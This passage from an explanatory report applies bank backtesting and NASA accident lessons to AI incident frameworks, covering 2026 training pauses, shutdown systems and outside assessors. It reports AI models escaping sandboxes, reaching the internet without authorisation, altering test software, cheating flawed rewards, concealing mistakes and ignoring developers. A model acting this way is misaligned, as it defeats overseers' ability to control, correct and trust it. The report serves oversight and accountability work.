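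The same applies if a failure recurs after the developer has supposedly fixed its cause, because one recurrence shows that the fix was inadequate. Stopping a single run is much less disruptive than stopping all training, so a framework could require the developer to stop the affected run after any boundary violation and use the count to decide on any broader response.

### How bank regulators count a model's failures

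Under rules the Basel Committee published in 1996, a bank uses a model to estimate a daily trading loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, regulators count the exceptions, which are days when the bank lost more than the estimate. An accurate model produces an average of 2.5 exceptions over that period.

The count determines a multiplier, which regulators apply to the model's average estimate to calculate how much capital the bank needs:

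| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

An accurate model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years but reaches the red zone in only about one year in 4,000. The test is weaker at detecting bad models. A model that has exceptions on 2% of days, twice as many as it should, stays green 44% of the time and reaches red about 3% of the time. The Basel Committee accepted this trade-off, and the yellow zone exists because an intermediate number of exceptions could come from either an accurate or a bad model.

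In the yellow zone, supervisors can consider the bank's explanation before they raise the multiplier, but in the red zone they presume that the model is at fault. The EU relaxed even this presumption after markets fell sharply in 2020 and many banks had a run of exceptions at once. It changed its law to let supervisors disregard exceptions that did not result from flaws in the model.

AI developers have too few serious events to copy the system directly, but they could use it for common, mild failures. Suppose a developer forecasts the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and sets an upper limit for each, which it expects the actual rate to exceed in 5% of releases. If the forecasts are sound and their errors independent, three or more rates will exceed their limits in 7.5% of releases, and four or more in 1.6%. The developer could require extra monitoring when three rates exceed their limits,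 and a wider safety buffer when four or more do. But one flaw in the simulation could make several forecasts wrong at once, so the developer should check the false alarm rate against past releases.

Gradual penalties are also easier to enforce. A regulator will hesitate to close a bank over one bad year, but can raise its capital requirement by a sixth without causing a crisis.

### The pauses of 2026

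The table below covers the main pauses and the cancelled release as the companies had described them by December 2026.

| | Trigger | Change | Condition for restarting | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April. | Flawed environments were appearing faster than staff could review them. | Anthropic rebuilt the software and its review process. | Anthropic had to recertify each repaired environment. | Internal review |
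| Anthropic paused hacking tests and higher-risk training environments in the summer. | Claude models had accessed outside systems without authorisation. | A live classifier blocks escape attempts, and outside testers follow new rules. | The new measures had to be in place. Some environments also needed a manual review or an updated classifier. | Anthropic planned a METR review. |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer. | Its agents had breached Hugging Face, and Astra showed signs of Critical hacking ability. | OpenAI strengthened isolation and monitored more training and tests. | Each type of work had to meet the new security standard. | METR and Redwood reviewed the agents' behaviour, but not the restart. |
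| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models in September. | A model in training reached an outside chatbot. | Training moved offline. | The new offline environment had to be in place. | Four assessors signed agreements in November, after the restart. |
| OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. | Internal tests found more deception and more unauthorised action than in GPT-6 Astra. | OpenAI kept the model back. | None for this version, but OpenAI may train successors from the same base model. | Internal decision |

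OpenAI had set the Critical threshold in advance. As far as the companies have disclosed, they decided on the other responses after seeing what had gone wrong. Fortune (2026) described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. However, OpenAI had earlier paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents in which steps that each looked acceptable led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

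Anthropic's April freeze is the most thorough example of large-scale corrective action. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments then in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. They reinstated each one only after fixing it. To test whether such flaws matter, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments known to be vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how much the freeze helped, because the experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed environments than ordinary training.

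Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not detect the misalignment behind its summer incidents. According to its follow-up assessment, it has since added tests of similar situations, including a badly configured hacking task with no permitted solution.

OpenAI restarted training for the second time on 1 October but announced it only on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The same day, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how its strongest models had attacked the new environment and found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Outsiders could not question the restart until three weeks after it happened. A framework could require developers to publish the conditions for a restart when the pause begins.

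On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a fix for the shutdown failure. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job receives an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. If someone revokes the permission, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs stop.

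The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives an instruction to stop. In September, most of the delay came before that, while staff were deciding. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model can now give the instruction itself, which could remove that delay. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or how often the alert was false.

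The GPT-6.1 Astra decision relied instead on comparing the model with its predecessor. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the new model was less honest about its actions and more willing to push ahead without permission. This kind of comparison doesn't require a count of accidents, and it revealed a problem before release. But a developer that accepts a 10% increase in deception at each of seven releases will end up with almost twice as much as it started with (1.1<sup>7</sup> = 1.95), so the framework also needs a limit that stays the same for every model.

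### Steps before restarting

The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA include a sequence for recovery, which National Law Review summarises. An operator should:

1. Rebuild the model, its software and its tool settings from verified copies.
2. Repair or report every vulnerability the agent exploited.
3. Confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work.
4. Check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident.
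5. Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk that the organisation has accepted.
6. Write an after-action report.

Verified copies matter because an agent may have altered the ones in use, as OpenAI's agents did when they replaced test software. Recording the accepted risk makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew about it.

The practices leave the final decision to the developer. It should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA. Leaders also bear the losses from staying paused, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of safety. The agencies recommend using outside auditors to assess the controls, but don't give them a veto. A developer could go further by having an auditor confirm steps 3 and 4 before the restart, which would take days, while a full investigation might take months.

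### Safety cases and outside assessors

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to training runs, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

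The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, under which developers would store transcripts where nobody can alter them, pause a run automatically after a priority alert, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is in a test. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

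Safety cases and triggers would work well together if each claim in a safety case were listed with the evidence that would overturn it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models. One is that the models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's intentions during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove that claim, and the framework could state beforehand which activities would then have to stop. Another claim is that training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, and no single event could settle it.

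Apollo and three other outside assessors signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms under which six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that. Zvi considers the assessors a good choice, but notes that they have less than the employee-level access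 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. If Apollo started when it signed, it will finish around March 2027, more than five months after training resumed.

### Whether organisations learn from failure

Research on other industries gives some reason to expect that serious failures lead to improvement. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied several thousand orbital rocket launches from 1957 onwards, using statistical models to separate the effects of an organisation's past failures and successes. They found that failures improved later performance more than successes did, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly.

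Launches are close to a best case for learning, because everyone notices when a rocket explodes, organisations often fly the same design for years, and investigators know how many launches succeeded. The study was also observational, so an organisation with many early failures may have improved partly because its design matured, regardless of what it learned from each accident.

Improvement after a failure may not last. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) studied drug companies and described them as alternating between learning and forgetting. A serious error draws attention to safety, but as time passes without another, attention shifts back to goals such as innovation, and the risk of a new error grows.

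The speed of forgetting varies, but economists have measured it in manufacturing. Lanier Benkard (2000) used the hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 airliner to estimate that the company lost nearly 40% of its accumulated experience a year. If safety lessons faded at that rate, only about 37% would remain after two years. Assembling aircraft is very different from supervising AI agents, so the figure is only an indication, but it supports repeating post-incident drills every year.

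Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how an organisation can grow used to warnings. Vaughan, a sociologist, used NASA's records and interviews to trace decisions about the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the rockets' sections, and engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When damage appeared in 1981, they analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Later flights brought more damage, and the engineers widened the range they considered normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven crew.

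Vaughan found that staff had mostly followed the rules, so enforcing them more strictly would not have prevented the accident. A trigger tied to the original expectation might have prevented it. For example, if the design allowed no damage, two damaged flights could have forced a halt until someone outside the programme approved a new limit.

The records also contained a clearer warning than the engineers saw. On the night before the launch, they discussed flights on which the rings had suffered damage, and these had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included:

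| Temperature at launch | Flights with examined boosters | Flights with damage to these joints |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) later estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure, compared with about 2% at 60°F. Their estimates depended on records of exposure, including the flights on which nothing went wrong.

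One case can't establish how often tolerated deviations lead to disaster, since most probably don't, and the harmless ones rarely get written about. But the pattern recurred at NASA. Insulating foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on most flights for which investigators had pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, foam damage destroyed Columbia. An AI developer can guard against this by listing every deviation it has accepted, with the original limit, who accepted it and when the permission expires.

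### Judging a framework by what happens next

After an incident, a developer usually announces a plan. OpenAI divided its plan after the Hugging Face breach into security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. An item in such a plan needs an owner, a deadline and a check that it works before it counts as a corrective action.

Three measures would help an outsider judge whether a framework is producing improvement:

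| Measure | How to calculate it | Easiest way to game it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Share of incidents with the same cause as an earlier one | Define each cause so narrowly that none repeats | An outsider assigns causes from a list fixed in advance. |
| Time to detection | Median time from an event to its discovery | Stop searching old logs | The developer plants test events and publishes how long staff take to find them. |
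| Verified corrective actions | Share of due actions that have passed their check | Add many easy actions | An outsider chooses the most important actions and repeats a sample of the checks. |

OpenAI's agents reached the internet from restricted environments in May, July and September 2026. They used different weaknesses, so a developer could report no recurrences if it defined the cause as a particular flaw, but would have to report two if it defined the cause as a route from training or testing to the internet.

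Figures for a particular behaviour have the same problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI's monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for itself during training. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%, about an eighth as high. But an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote a different kind of instruction into 27 of its summaries, including one to ignore messages from developers. Whether the behaviour became rarer or changed form depends on how someone defines it, and the percentages include only what the monitors recognised.

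Time to detection can get worse when a developer searches harder. Suppose a company has found four incidents after 5, 10, 15 and 20 days, and a search of older logs then turns up three more that had each gone undetected for 200 days. The median rises from 12.5 days to 20 and the mean from 12.5 to about 93, even though the company now knows more. Anthropic's record changed in this way. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the company in a letter because its earliest known breach, from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic then found the January breach, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

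Grouping incidents by when they happened makes the measure fairer, because a developer can then compare how quickly it found this year's incidents with how quickly it found last year's. The developer should also track how quickly it finds safeguards that have failed silently. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractor conversations for eleven months, and a list of incidents alone would not include that gap.

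A developer can also choose when a reporting deadline starts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that OpenAI will publish incidents within six business days if it considers them "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they need a closer look. Cases involving other companies can take longer. These deadlines are useful, but a developer could meet them all and still publish late by being slow to call an incident ready. Publishing the dates when each incident happened and was discovered would expose the delay.

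The share of verified actions is the easiest figure to inflate. A company that completes 18 small actions and leaves two difficult ones unfinished can report 90%, even if those two would have prevented the next breach. The check may also be too narrow. In early July, OpenAI could have verified that it had closed the flaw its agents had used, but they would still have escaped through another the next day. It would have been better to tell agents to try to escape by any route. Outside verification has a precedent in American air safety, where the National Transportation Safety Board decides whether responses to its recommendations are acceptable.

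No set of measures can stop people who are determined to game it. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* makes this argument in discussing David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. When Robinson resigned in 2026, he called for attention to culture as well as rules. Employees are most likely to know that a cause was renamed or a search called off, so a framework should let them tell the outside assessor without asking a manager or waiting for the company to confirm it.
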